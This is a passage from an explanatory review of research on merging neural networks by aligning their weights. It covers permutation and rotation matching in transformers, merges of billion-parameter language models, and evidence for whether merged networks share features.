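- *Semi-permutations* can also split a unit into weighted copies. This works for ReLU because ReLU(x) = ReLU(0.3x) + ReLU(0.7x), and likewise for any other two positive shares that add up to 1.
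- *Orthogonal maps* are rotations and reflections, which RMSNorm allows.
- *Invertible maps* are any linear maps that can be undone. Attention allows them, as we saw earlier with the query and key weights.

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with query, key, value and output weight matrices. The product of the query and key matrices determines which positions the head draws information from, and the product of the value and output matrices determines what it passes on. Invertible maps can change the matrices without changing these two products. Theus and colleagues therefore use the products to compare each head in A with each head in B, then solve another assignment problem to find the best pairing.

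For the residual stream, they stack all the weights that read from or write to it and find the orthogonal map that brings B's stack closest to A's. This is the Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution using singular vectors. For the feed-forward layers, the ordinary hidden layers between the attention layers, they use the usual reordering.

The steps so far are all weight matching. Learned matching then refines the result on training data. At each step, it averages the two networks with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, measures the averaged network's loss, and adjusts the maps to lower it. After each adjustment, it replaces the maps with the nearest reorderings and the nearest orthogonal map, so B's function never changes.

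Theus and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch. The Vision Transformer, an image classifier, had 6 layers, 8 heads and a residual stream of 256 numbers, which comes to roughly 3 million weights. The language model was a reduced GPT-2 with 6 layers, 8 heads and a stream of 512 numbers, trained on BookCorpus, a collection of books. The barriers were:

| Method | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
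|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering the stream only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Unlike the image classifiers, the language models don't merge perfectly. A language model's loss can be converted to perplexity, which is roughly the number of word pieces that are plausible as the next one. A barrier of 0.41 means that perplexity along the line rises to about 1.5 times that of the original models. For plain averaging, the factor is about 77.

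The last two rows of the table show how much the rotation matters. They also raise a concern about premise 4. A rotation of 512 dimensions has 130,816 numbers to adjust, and learned matching adjusts them specifically to make the merge work, so the search might be flexible enough to connect any two networks. Two findings by Theus and colleagues suggest that it isn't. When they started learned matching without weight matching first, the Vision Transformers still had a barrier after 15 passes through the data. When they started from the weight-matching solution, the barrier reached zero in one or two passes. Learned matching also hardly changed that solution. The pairings of units and heads stayed essentially the same, and the rotation mostly shifted by angles of less than 45 degrees. Most of the alignment therefore comes from weight matching, which doesn't use the loss.

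A smaller set of maps can also lower the barrier substantially. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) allows reordering the stream's coordinates and flipping their signs, so a coordinate in one network can match the negative of a coordinate in the other. For two language models with about 10 million parameters, trained briefly from different seeds, reordering alone lowered the barrier from 1.68 to 0.66, and adding sign flips lowered it to 0.42.

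### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models replace each feed-forward layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that decides how much each expert contributes for a given input. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) extended weight matching to this design by reordering the experts, along with their gate weights, and the units inside each expert. Adding the same amount to every expert's gate score also leaves the output unchanged, but Tran and colleagues showed that this symmetry has no effect on the barrier.

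One method for aligning mixture-of-experts networks first matches the experts, either by their gate weights or by a summary of each expert's weights that doesn't depend on the order of its units. It then runs ordinary weight matching inside each matched pair. Four experts have only 24 possible orders, so the order chosen in the first step could be compared with all of them. In 12-layer Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the chosen order ranked between second and fifth on average. Its barrier exceeded the lowest one by at most 3.4% of the difference between the barrier without alignment and the lowest barrier. The reported barriers were low both for designs that use every expert and for those that use only the top two, on datasets up to ImageNet and the One Billion Word text collection.

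This test is much easier than it sounds. Tran and colleagues took a pretrained transformer, inserted new expert layers with random weights, and trained only those layers, using a different seed for each copy. The rest of the network was identical across copies, so the experts read from and wrote to the same residual stream and had to serve the same function. Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with Vicuna, retrained units also matched the originals when the rest of the model stayed fixed. Neither result shows whether two mixture-of-experts models trained separately from the start would merge.

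### Does the optimiser matter?

Two networks could fail to merge because their optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, favour different kinds of solution. AdamW, the standard choice for large models, tends to produce weight matrices with a few very large singular values, while the newer Muon spreads them more evenly. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models of about 30 million parameters with each optimiser on five text datasets, and aligned pairs with Theus and colleagues' method.

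| Optimiser for both models | Barrier on the straight line | Barrier on a path with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Muon | 0.18 to 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The choice of optimiser made little difference. The straight-line barriers are close to the 0.41 that Theus and colleagues found, which suggests that their result wasn't peculiar to one pair of models. The much lower barriers in the last column aren't evidence for premise 1, because the bend is a third set of weights that Zhang and colleagues trained to have a low loss.

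They also used bent paths to connect models trained with AdamW to models trained with Muon. The optimiser can matter more in very narrow networks. For a network with two hidden units, Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset on which AdamW and Muon favour perfect solutions that cannot be connected by any path of zero loss.

### From small models to billions of parameters

Li and Shen (2026) ran the largest tests so far in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, using publicly available models instead of training their own. They extend learned matching by also adjusting the invertible maps inside the attention heads and by transforming both networks instead of only one. Transforming both adds no new possibilities, because any two maps are equivalent to a single map applied to one of the networks, but it makes the search easier. For the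 mid-sized Vision Transformer in their tests, the barrier was 2.00 with Theus and colleagues' method and 0.82 with Li and Shen's.

| Models | Test data | Barrier without alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, small | ImageNet | 6.58 | 1.11 |
| Vision Transformer, large | ImageNet | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | WikiText | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | WikiText | 4.60 | 0.23 |
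| Pythia, 6.9 billion | WikiText | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | WikiText | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | WikiText | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Weight matching alone had worked quite well for the small transformers, but it did almost nothing for these larger models. It left the large Vision Transformer's barrier at 6.48 and slightly raised the barrier for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. At this scale, the low barriers depend on a search that uses the loss.

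There are two reasons to discount the Pythia results. First, the research group EleutherAI trained both models in each pair on the same large text collection, with duplicates removed for one of them. Second, Li and Shen don't report whether the two models had different starting weights. Shared starting weights could make the models easier to align, though they wouldn't explain the whole result, since the barriers without alignment are high. After alignment, barriers remained higher for the Hugging Face pair, which was trained on two different text collections, and for the OLMo pair.

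The barrier on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, also understates the damage from merging. The two 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models have perplexities of about 13 on this text, and their aligned average has 15.7. But a tenth of the way along the line between them, the perplexity is 9.7, much better than either original. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText's own training articles, which presumably tuned the models along the line to Wikipedia prose as well as aligning them. On other tasks, the merged models do far worse than the originals. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia answers 71% of questions correctly on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, while the merged model answers 56%, not far above guessing. On a set of easy school science questions, accuracy drops from 57% to 37%.

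How far premise 1 holds therefore depends a lot on the architecture. It holds fully for simple networks on MNIST, very wide convolutional classifiers on CIFAR-10, and small Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At ImageNet scale it holds only in part. The merged large Vision Transformer stays above 69% accuracy all along the line between the two originals, compared with 0.1% for plain averaging, but the originals reach 83% and 86%. The premise holds least well for language models. Small ones trained from different seeds keep a barrier of roughly 0.2 to 0.45 after the best alignment, and none of these studies produced a large merged model that kept the originals' abilities beyond the text used to align them.

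## What alignment brings together

Premise 2 is that alignment pairs units or directions that have the same function in both networks. A low barrier isn't enough to show whether this is true, so researchers have examined hidden layers, mostly those of image classifiers.

### Inside a merged network

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared the activations of merged networks with those of the originals. In almost every layer, the merged network's activations for an input pointed in nearly the same direction as the average of the two originals' activations. They call this layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC) and define it as

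c · f(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) = λf(θ_A) + (1 − λ)f(θ_B)

where f(θ) stands for a layer's activations in the network with weights θ, and c is a positive scaling factor. The equation has to hold for every layer and every λ between 0 and 1.

To test it, Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine between the two sides, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It was close to 1 for copies that had split early in training and for independently trained networks after alignment. The cosine between the two original networks' activations was clearly lower, so the result isn't simply due to the networks already being the same.

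LLFC in the output layer guarantees that merging two accurate networks produces an accurate one. When both originals give the correct class their highest logit, that class also has the highest average logit, so the merged network can be wrong only on inputs where at least one original is wrong. If each original is wrong on at most 3% of inputs, the merged network is wrong on at most 6%.

Zhou and colleagues proved that two conditions together produce LLFC. One is that ReLU behaves like a linear function on the two networks' values:

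ReLU(λa + (1 − λ)b) = λReLU(a) + (1 − λ)ReLU(b)

Here a and b are the sums that reach two matched units. The equation holds whenever a and b have the same sign. For a = 2 and b = 4, both sides equal 3 at the midpoint, but for a = −2 and b = 4, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. Matched units should therefore be active for the same inputs. After alignment, the gap between the two sides was a small fraction of what it had been before. This is some evidence for premise 2 at the level of units, but the gap is measured over a whole layer at once, so the most active units dominate the result.

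The other condition, commutativity, concerns the cross terms from the first section, in which one network's weights multiply the other's activations. With W for a layer's weights and h for the activations it receives, commutativity means that

W_A h_A + W_B h_B = W_A h_B + W_B h_A

At the midpoint, the merged layer computes a quarter of the sum of all four terms. If the cross terms have the same sum as the networks' own terms, the result is ½(W_A h_A + W_B h_B), the average of the two layers' separate outputs. Under the other condition, ReLU preserves this average, so the next layer also starts from averaged activations.

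We can also write commutativity as (W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B) = 0. This condition doesn't require equal weights or equal activations. Suppose a unit in A has weights (1, 2) and receives activations (3, 1), while its partner in B has weights (1, 5) and receives (7, 1). Their sums are 5 and 12. The merged unit has weights (1, 3.5), receives (5, 1) and computes 8.5, exactly the average of the two sums. The networks differ in the first activation, where their weights agree, and in the second weight, where their activations agree.

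Another experiment bears more directly on premise 2. Zhou and colleagues fed the activations from one network's early layers into the other network's later layers, without training a layer to translate between them. This worked for pairs that satisfied LLFC, so in those pairs the later layers of one network can use what the early layers of the other compute.

LLFC alone would be much weaker evidence, because two networks with no common features can satisfy it. For example, if A uses only the first half of the units in every layer and B only the second half, with no biases, all the cross terms are zero. The merged network's first hidden layer contains the average of the two networks' activations, the second contains half the average, and the third a quarter. The activations have the same direction as the average in every layer, but c doubles from one layer to the next. Ito and colleagues describe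 a pattern of this kind, which they call exponentially weighted connectivity, in their work on very wide networks that merge without reordering.

The scaling factor c therefore helps to tell the two cases apart. Zhou and colleagues found that it was usually close to 1, which suggests that their networks' computations overlapped instead of running side by side, although normalisation layers, which rescale activations, could hide some of the shrinkage. In *Vanishing Feature*, Qu and Horváth (2025) identify a related weakening as a common cause of failed merges, in which the part of the activations that depends on the input fades as it passes through the merged network. They use this to explain why it helps to reorder the units and to normalise the activations after merging.

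### How far weight matching moves the weights

The product (W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B) is zero if either factor is zero. Weight matching minimizes the first factor and activation matching minimizes the second, which is how Zhou and colleagues justify both methods. A natural reading is that matching works by making the networks nearly identical.

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, showed that weight matching doesn't bring two networks' weights much closer together. They measured the distance between the weights before and after matching for VGG-11 at 4 times its standard width, ResNet-20 at 16 times, and simple networks with three hidden layers.

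| Network and dataset | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Barrier at midpoint | Barrier predicted from the endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 800 | 746 | 6.6% | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 711 | 661 | 7.0% | 0.17 | 7.52 |
| Simple network, Fashion-MNIST | 122 | 100 | 17.9% | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| Simple network, MNIST | 81 | 65 | 20.3% | −0.03 | 0.04 |

(Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. A negative barrier means that the merged network has a lower loss than the average of the originals' losses.)

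These reductions are small. Two unrelated weight vectors with millions of entries are usually almost at right angles. If two networks' weight vectors start at right angles and have equal length, a 7% reduction in the distance between them raises their cosine similarity from 0 to only about 0.13, and a 20% reduction raises it to about 0.37.

The last column of the table comes from a separate check of whether the networks are close together after matching. If they were, the slope and curvature of the loss at each network would predict the barrier between them. The prediction works for MNIST but is far too high for the other three, so those networks are still far apart after matching, even though they merge well.

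### A few strong directions

Ito and colleagues explain this with singular vectors. Ten networks trained from different seeds had nearly identical singular values in their hidden layers, consistent with the pattern Khan and colleagues report. In the output layer, the values differed by a roughly constant factor, which doesn't change which class a classifier picks. The networks therefore differ mostly in the directions of their singular vectors.

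Ito and colleagues proved that weight matching is equivalent to choosing the reorderings that maximise

Σ sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ (uᵢᴬ · Puⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · P′vⱼᴮ)

where u, v and s are a matrix's output directions, input directions and singular values, P reorders the layer's own units, P′ reorders those of the layer before, and the sum covers all layers and all pairs of directions i and j. Each pair counts in proportion to the product of its singular values. If both networks have singular values of 5 and 0.1, as in the earlier example of a weight matrix, a match between the two strong directions counts 2,500 times as much as a match between the two weak ones. The search will therefore give up many weak directions to bring a strong one into line.

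To measure the result, they define a score R, which is the same sum without the singular values, divided by the number of singular values:

R = Σ (uᵢᴬ · Puⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · P′vⱼᴮ) / (number of singular values)

R is 1 if all the directions coincide and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Ito and colleagues also computed R for only the strong directions, those with a singular value of at least 30% of the network's largest.

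R measures whether the two layers do the same thing on a common subspace. Individual directions don't have to correspond, because the sum includes every pair i and j. R is also 1 if B's strong directions are mixtures of A's, as long as the input and output directions are mixed in the same way.

Without matching, R between the two original networks was almost zero. Weight matching raised it, especially for the strong directions, but only to about 0.2 for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. The merged network resembles each original more closely than the originals resemble each other. For the simple networks, R between the merged network and each original exceeded 0.8 for the strong directions. When Ito and colleagues included all directions, matching made no difference to R between the merged network and the originals.

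A few strong directions can be enough because a layer's output depends on the inputs it receives. In one of Ito and colleagues' examples, two 3-by-3 matrices have nearly the same singular values (about 1.32, 0.96 and 0.28) but share only their strongest input and output directions. The distance between the matrices is about three quarters of the size of either one, but their outputs are practically identical for any input along the shared direction.

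In the trained networks, the inputs to the hidden layers tended to lie along the strong directions. An input's effect on the output along each direction is its size in that direction multiplied by the singular value. If an input is 10 times as large along a direction with singular value 5 as along one with singular value 0.1, its effect on the output is 500 times as large along the first.

This also explains commutativity. The weights can differ greatly with almost no effect on the activations that reach the layer. Zhou and colleagues had similarly suggested that reordering works because activations vary in only a few dimensions. Ito and colleagues reply that this isn't enough, because the activations must also lie along the directions that weight matching aligns.

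High overlap between strong directions doesn't guarantee a good merge. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching reduced the distance by 27% and raised R for the strong directions to about 0.5, much higher than for the smaller networks. It also raised the merged network's accuracy from 0.2% for a plain average to 40%, still well below the originals' 76%. The inputs to ResNet-50's layers were not consistently largest along the strong directions, which Ito and colleagues suggest is one reason the merge failed.

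Their analysis also offers an explanation for why width helps. In wider networks, strong directions make up a smaller share of the total, more of the input lies along them, and weight matching aligns them better. Stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) and higher learning rates also reduce the share of strong directions. Networks trained this way merged with a lower loss, as long as the original networks performed well.

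Activation matching is a useful check because it never compares weights. It reduced the distance between the two VGG-11s by 7.2%, slightly more than weight matching did, and gave similar values of R. The two methods use different information but bring the same kind of directions together, which is hard to explain if the matching is arbitrary. Their agreement seems to depend on training. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, weight matching performs as well as activation matching only on trained networks, because it relies on large weights that appear later in training.

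### The same barrier without the alignment

Ito and colleagues then examined the search that minimises the merged network's loss directly. The barriers were again low, at 0.06 for VGG-11 and 0.12 for ResNet-20. But R for the strong directions was only 0.036 and 0.013, and the distance between the networks didn't shrink. Among the many possible orderings, the search had found some that keep the barrier low without bringing the strong directions together.

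For these merges, premise 2 fails, at least as far as R can show.

The difference between the two methods shows up when a third network is added. Ito and colleagues aligned networks B and C separately to network A, then measured the barrier between B and C, which they had never aligned to each other. B and C should also be aligned with each other if their neurons were matched to A's by common features, but not necessarily if the neurons were reordered only to make averaging with A work.

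| Method and network | Barrier, A and B | Barrier, A and C | Barrier, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matching, VGG-11 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Minimising the loss, VGG-11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 2.17 |
| Weight matching, ResNet-20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Minimising the loss, ResNet-20 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 1.69 |

The comparison is cleanest for VGG-11, where the two methods did about equally well on the pairs they aligned. Between B and C, however, the barrier was 15 times as high after minimising the loss as after weight matching. Averaging B and C lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points after weight matching and 32 points after minimising the loss. R between B and C was also clearly above zero after weight matching, so their strong directions had lined up through A.

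This is probably the best evidence in this literature that weight matching finds something the networks have in common. However, the match is worse when it is indirect. For ResNet-20, the loss of accuracy rises from about 3 points for the aligned pairs to 7 for B and C.

Suitable orderings may still exist for B and C, even though the loss-minimising search failed to find them. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, extended the search to several networks at once. The merged network's test loss stayed close to that of the originals, and the barriers between all pairs were small. The loss around the merged network also became flatter as they added more networks. These results support the strong form of Entezari and colleagues' conjecture, but they are less informative about features because the search again uses the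 loss.

### Single units or mixtures of units

Two networks could still share strong directions because their units correspond one to one. In *Harmony in Diversity*, Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues (2024) tested this with two ResNet-20s, 8 times as wide as usual and trained on CIFAR-100. They correlated the activations of each unit in one network with those of every unit in the other. If the units corresponded, each would have one correlation near 1 and the rest near zero. Instead, each unit's five highest correlations were all fairly high, and none was close to 1.

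Horoi and colleagues conclude that what one unit computes in the first network is spread over several units in the second. The second network might instead contain several imperfect copies of that unit, which would produce a similar pattern. Either way, one-to-one matching discards information. In their experiments, it left 25 to 50% of units without their most correlated partner, just as it had to separate units A1 and B1 in the earlier example of activation matching.

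Their own method, CCA Merge, matches mixtures of units, using a statistical technique called canonical correlation analysis:

1. Find a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units whose values are as strongly correlated as possible across inputs.
2. Find the next most correlated pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and repeat until the sums cover the whole layer.
3. Combine the sums into a linear map from B's layer to A's, apply it to B's weights, and apply its inverse to B's next layer.
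4. Average the two networks.

CCA Merge finds the exact relation in the earlier example, where one layer has units a and b and the other has a + b and a − b. But the transformed B may no longer compute the same function, because ReLU doesn't commute with arbitrary linear maps. CCA Merge therefore doesn't satisfy premise 1, but comparing it with reordering on the same networks still shows how much one-to-one matching misses.

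| Network and dataset | Originals | Activation matching | Weight matching | CCA Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, standard width | 87.3% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 82.7% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, 8 times as wide | 88.2% | 62.6% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100, standard width | 69.2% | 28.8% | 21.4% | 31.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100, 8 times as wide | 78.8% | 72.9% | 74.3% | 75.1% |

For VGG-11, mixtures recover most of the accuracy that reordering loses. This gap may depend on the set-up, since Ito and colleagues' merged VGG-11s reached 85% accuracy with weight matching at only 4 times the standard width. For the wide ResNet-20, mixtures add less than one percentage point, so matching single units works nearly as well.

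All the methods fail on the narrow ResNet-20, but this may have little to do with its features. *Debugging ReBasin* describes a test that runs both networks, averages their aligned activations, and then adds the constraints of a real weight merge one at a time. In narrow ResNets, most of the damage came from the constraint that a single alignment of the residual stream must work at several positions in the network.

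Horoi and colleagues also merged larger groups by aligning every network to one reference network. Merging 20 ResNets instead of 2 reduced accuracy by less than 4 percentage points with CCA Merge and by about 15 with activation matching. For VGG-11, accuracy stayed at around 80% with CCA Merge when five networks were merged, but fell below 20% with every other method once there were more than three. If each pair of networks had only its own accidental similarities, adding networks should have reduced accuracy more than it did. The result suggests that the whole group shares much of what the networks have in common.

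Matches between individual units were much less consistent. Horoi and colleagues matched B's units to C's directly, and then indirectly through A. With one-to-one matching, more than half of B's units got a different partner in C by the indirect route. *C²M³* (2024) describes the same problem. Matching A to B, B to C and C back to A generally doesn't return every unit to its original position. Even with two networks, Crisostomi notes, the matching from A to B need not be the reverse of the matching from B to A.

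*C²M³* removes the inconsistency by matching every network to one shared ordering of units, called the universe. Two networks are then always matched through this ordering, so matching them directly gives the same result as matching them through other networks. But the method guarantees this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the networks have units in common.

Searches that get stuck may cause some of the inconsistency, but probably not all of it, since weight matching recovered the exact order of the units in Ainsworth and colleagues' shuffled copies. When networks are trained independently, many units in one seem to have several about equally good matches in the other.

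One result does favour a closer correspondence between units. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* used iterative magnitude pruning, which repeatedly trains a network and deletes its smallest weights until few connections remain. The researchers reordered one network's pattern of surviving connections to match a second network, then applied it to the second network's starting weights. The second network trained to the same accuracy as the unpruned one. The pattern specifies which unit connects to which, so the matching must preserve something about the units' roles. But the second network still had to learn the values of its remaining weights, so the pattern shows where connections are useful but not what they compute.

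Of the three meanings of "the networks learned the same thing", the evidence best fits a common subspace, and mainly the strong directions within it. This would explain how B and C can merge fairly well after weight matching to A, even though many units are paired differently depending on the route. If several units are nearly interchangeable, swapping them changes the list of pairs but hardly affects the strong directions. A common subspace would also fit with Zhu and colleagues' failure to find matching units in unrelated language models. However, R is only about 0.2 for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, so even the strong directions of two networks that merge well remain largely different.

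## Merges that work without shared features

Premise 3 says that a merge works because the alignment pairs units or directions that do the same job. But two networks can also merge because they hardly use the same units at all. Take two new networks, A and B, each with two inputs, x and y, and a hidden layer of four units. A uses only units 1 and 2, and B uses only units 3 and 4:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Network's output |
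|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's activations | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | 0 | 0 | |
| A's output weights | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | x |
| B's activations | 0 | 0 | ReLU(y) | ReLU(−y) | |
| B's output weights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | absolute value of y |

For x = 3 and y = −2, A outputs 3 and B outputs 2. If we add the two networks' weights, the hidden activations are (3, 0, 0, 2) and the output is 5, the sum of the two outputs. If we average the weights, the activations are (1.5, 0, 0, 1). Averaging also halves the output weights, so the output is 1.25, a quarter of the sum. The same holds for every other input. The merged network contains both networks' computations, although they share no features and use different inputs.

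All the cross terms from the first section are zero here because A's output weights are zero wherever B's units are active, and vice versa.

Weight matching would make this merge fail. With the units in the order shown, the similarity between the two networks' weights is 0. Moving B's unit 3 to position 1 raises the similarity to 1, because that unit and A's unit 1 have the same output weight. But after averaging, unit 1 computes ReLU((x + y)/2), which mixes the two inputs. The merged network then outputs 2 for the inputs (2, 2) and 0.5 for (2, −2), although A's and B's outputs sum to 4 in both cases.

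### Very wide networks merge without alignment

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito and colleagues found that trained networks can behave much like this example. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different seeds and averaged their weights without reordering any units. The merged network's accuracy rose steadily with width until it nearly matched the originals' accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the widest networks lost when averaged.

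| Network and dataset | Width | Loss of accuracy without reordering | Loss of accuracy after weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 16 times | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Simple network, Fashion-MNIST | 16 times | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 | 5.1 |

At these widths, weight matching helped only on MNIST, though it did lower the barrier in narrower networks. The evidence that it harms the wide ones is fairly weak, because each figure is an average over three merges and the results varied a lot (the standard deviation for VGG-11 after matching was 3.7 points). But the wide networks could clearly be merged without it.

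Ito and colleagues also shuffled the units of both networks at random before averaging, and the wide networks still merged well. We should expect this if the merge doesn't depend on which units end up in the same position. Crisostomi describes permutation symmetry as a primary obstacle to merging networks with different starting weights, which is true at ordinary widths but apparently not for networks this wide.

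### How the computations stay separate

Ito and colleagues explain these merges by a property they call layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity (LEWC):

f_ℓ(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) = λ^ℓ f_ℓ(θ_A) + (1 − λ)^ℓ f_ℓ(θ_B)

Here f_ℓ(θ) stands for the activations of layer ℓ in the network with weights θ. The equation must hold for every layer and every λ between 0 and 1. At the midpoint, both coefficients halve with each layer, as in the previous section's example of two networks that use different halves of every layer.

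They proved that two conditions together produce LEWC in networks without biases. One is weak additivity, the condition from the previous section that ReLU behaves like a linear function on the two networks' values. The other is reciprocal orthogonality, which means that each network's weights give zero when applied to the other network's activations:

W_A h_B = 0 and W_B h_A = 0

where W stands for a layer's weights and h for the activations it receives. This has to hold in every layer except the first, where both networks receive the same input.

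The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. In the first layer, the merged units receive λW_A x + (1 − λ)W_B x. By weak additivity, their activations are λh_A + (1 − λ)h_B. The second layer multiplies these activations by its own merged weights:

(λW_A + (1 − λ)W_B)(λh_A + (1 − λ)h_B) = λ²W_A h_A + (1 − λ)²W_B h_B + λ(1 − λ)(W_A h_B + W_B h_A)

Reciprocal orthogonality makes the last bracket zero. ReLU then acts on the two remaining terms separately, again by weak additivity, so the second layer's activations are λ² times A's plus (1 − λ)² times B's. This holds even though the coefficients no longer add up to 1, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Each further layer multiplies A's coefficient by another λ and B's by another 1 − λ.

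The merged network's logits are therefore a weighted sum of A's and B's logits, and it picks the same classes as a logit ensemble with the same weighting. This weighting changes quickly along the line. For a network with four layers of weights and λ = 0.6, A's logits count about 5 times as much as B's (0.6⁴ to 0.4⁴). Both networks have a substantial effect on the output only near the midpoint.

### Temperature calibration

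The shrinking logits raise the loss even when every prediction is right. With four layers of weights, the midpoint network's logits are one eighth of the ensemble's. Suppose the ensemble gives the correct class a logit of 4 and the only other class a logit of 0. The correct class then has a probability of 98%, for a loss of 0.02. The midpoint network's logits are 0.5 and 0, which give the correct class a probability of 62%, for a loss of 0.47.

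Temperature calibration corrects this by multiplying all of a network's logits by one positive number, which leaves its predictions unchanged. Ito and colleagues chose the number using 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the other 80%. With calibration but no reordering, the four wide networks had midpoint barriers between 0.01 and 0.09. Without calibration, a barrier remained even in the widest networks, so by the strict definition these networks aren't linearly mode connected, although their merged accuracy is high.

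### Why width and weight decay matter

Weak additivity holds in wide networks partly because it holds approximately for random vectors, regardless of training. Ito and colleagues proved that the cosine between ReLU(u + v) and ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) is about 0.93 for two random vectors u and v with many entries. A high cosine in this test is therefore poor evidence that two networks' units match.

The wide trained networks scored even higher than 0.93. Ito and colleagues attribute this to how few units the networks use. In every layer, the vast majority of units received inputs close to zero on all images. As the networks got wider, the share of these units grew, and the active units of the two networks overlapped less.

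A calculation shows why width would have this effect. Suppose each network uses 100 units in a layer, in random positions. About 20 of A's active units will coincide with active units of B in a layer of 512 units, but only about one will in a layer of 8,192. At that width, the two networks resemble the four-unit example, and shuffling their units at random makes no difference because nearly every order leaves almost no overlap between their active units.

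Ito and colleagues also tested reciprocal orthogonality by measuring the ratio of the size of W_A h_B to that of W_A h_A. In every layer except the first, the ratio fell as the networks got wider. They also applied A's weights to the merged network's activations. In wide networks, the result pointed in almost the same direction as W_A h_A, which suggests that merging in B hardly disturbed A's computation.

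Merging can work without shared features only if the weight matrices are approximately low-rank. If model A's weight matrix amplified every direction about equally, it would amplify model B's activations as much as model A's. A low-rank matrix shrinks most directions to nearly zero, and in a wide layer, model B's activations lie mostly along the directions that model A's weights shrink.

Low rank depends in turn on how the networks were trained. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025) found in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* that training pushes weight matrices towards low rank, and more so with stronger weight decay, higher learning rates or smaller batches. Ito and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.003 in most of their experiments. When they lowered it to 0.0001, the merged VGG-11s and ResNet-20s had large barriers, and weak additivity, reciprocal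 orthogonality and LEWC all failed.

This experiment supports the explanation but doesn't isolate rank as the cause, since weight decay affects much else in a network. Ito and colleagues also acknowledge that low rank doesn't guarantee that few units are active. They report only that rank and the number of active units changed together when they varied the weight decay. The optimiser mattered too. With Sophia, which also uses information about the curvature of the loss, the original networks were more accurate but merged less well, and a clear barrier remained for every network except the one trained on MNIST.

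Wide networks might also merge because their loss landscape is flat, so that almost any change to the weights does little harm. Ito and colleagues tested this by moving a network's weights in a random direction, by the same distance that separates it from the other trained network. The widest networks lost almost no accuracy. But the random change also barely altered their activations, because it was spread thinly over a huge number of weights, whereas two separately trained networks have quite different activations. Flatness also doesn't explain why a merged network's logits shrink or why it needs calibration.

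### Reordering units to keep the networks apart

Networks of ordinary width use a larger share of their units, so their computations collide when we average them. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, looked for reorderings that prevent this. Their search has the opposite aim to weight matching. For each hidden layer, it looks for the reordering P of B's units that minimises

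‖W_A P h_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ h_A‖²

averaged over a sample of inputs, where W_A and W_B are the weights of the next layer. The two terms measure how strongly each network's weights respond to the other's activations. If both networks in the four-unit example used units 1 and 2, the search would move B's active units to positions 3 and 4.

This is harder than the linear assignment problem in activation matching. The units' contributions to the next layer can add up or cancel out, so the best position for one unit depends on where the others are. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai therefore search for an approximate solution:

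1. Allow a soft ordering, in which each unit can be spread over several positions.
2. Find the exact reordering that promises the largest reduction in interference, which is a linear assignment problem.
3. Move the soft ordering part of the way towards it, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the improvement is negligible.
4. Take the exact reordering closest to the result, or a better one if the search came across it on the way.

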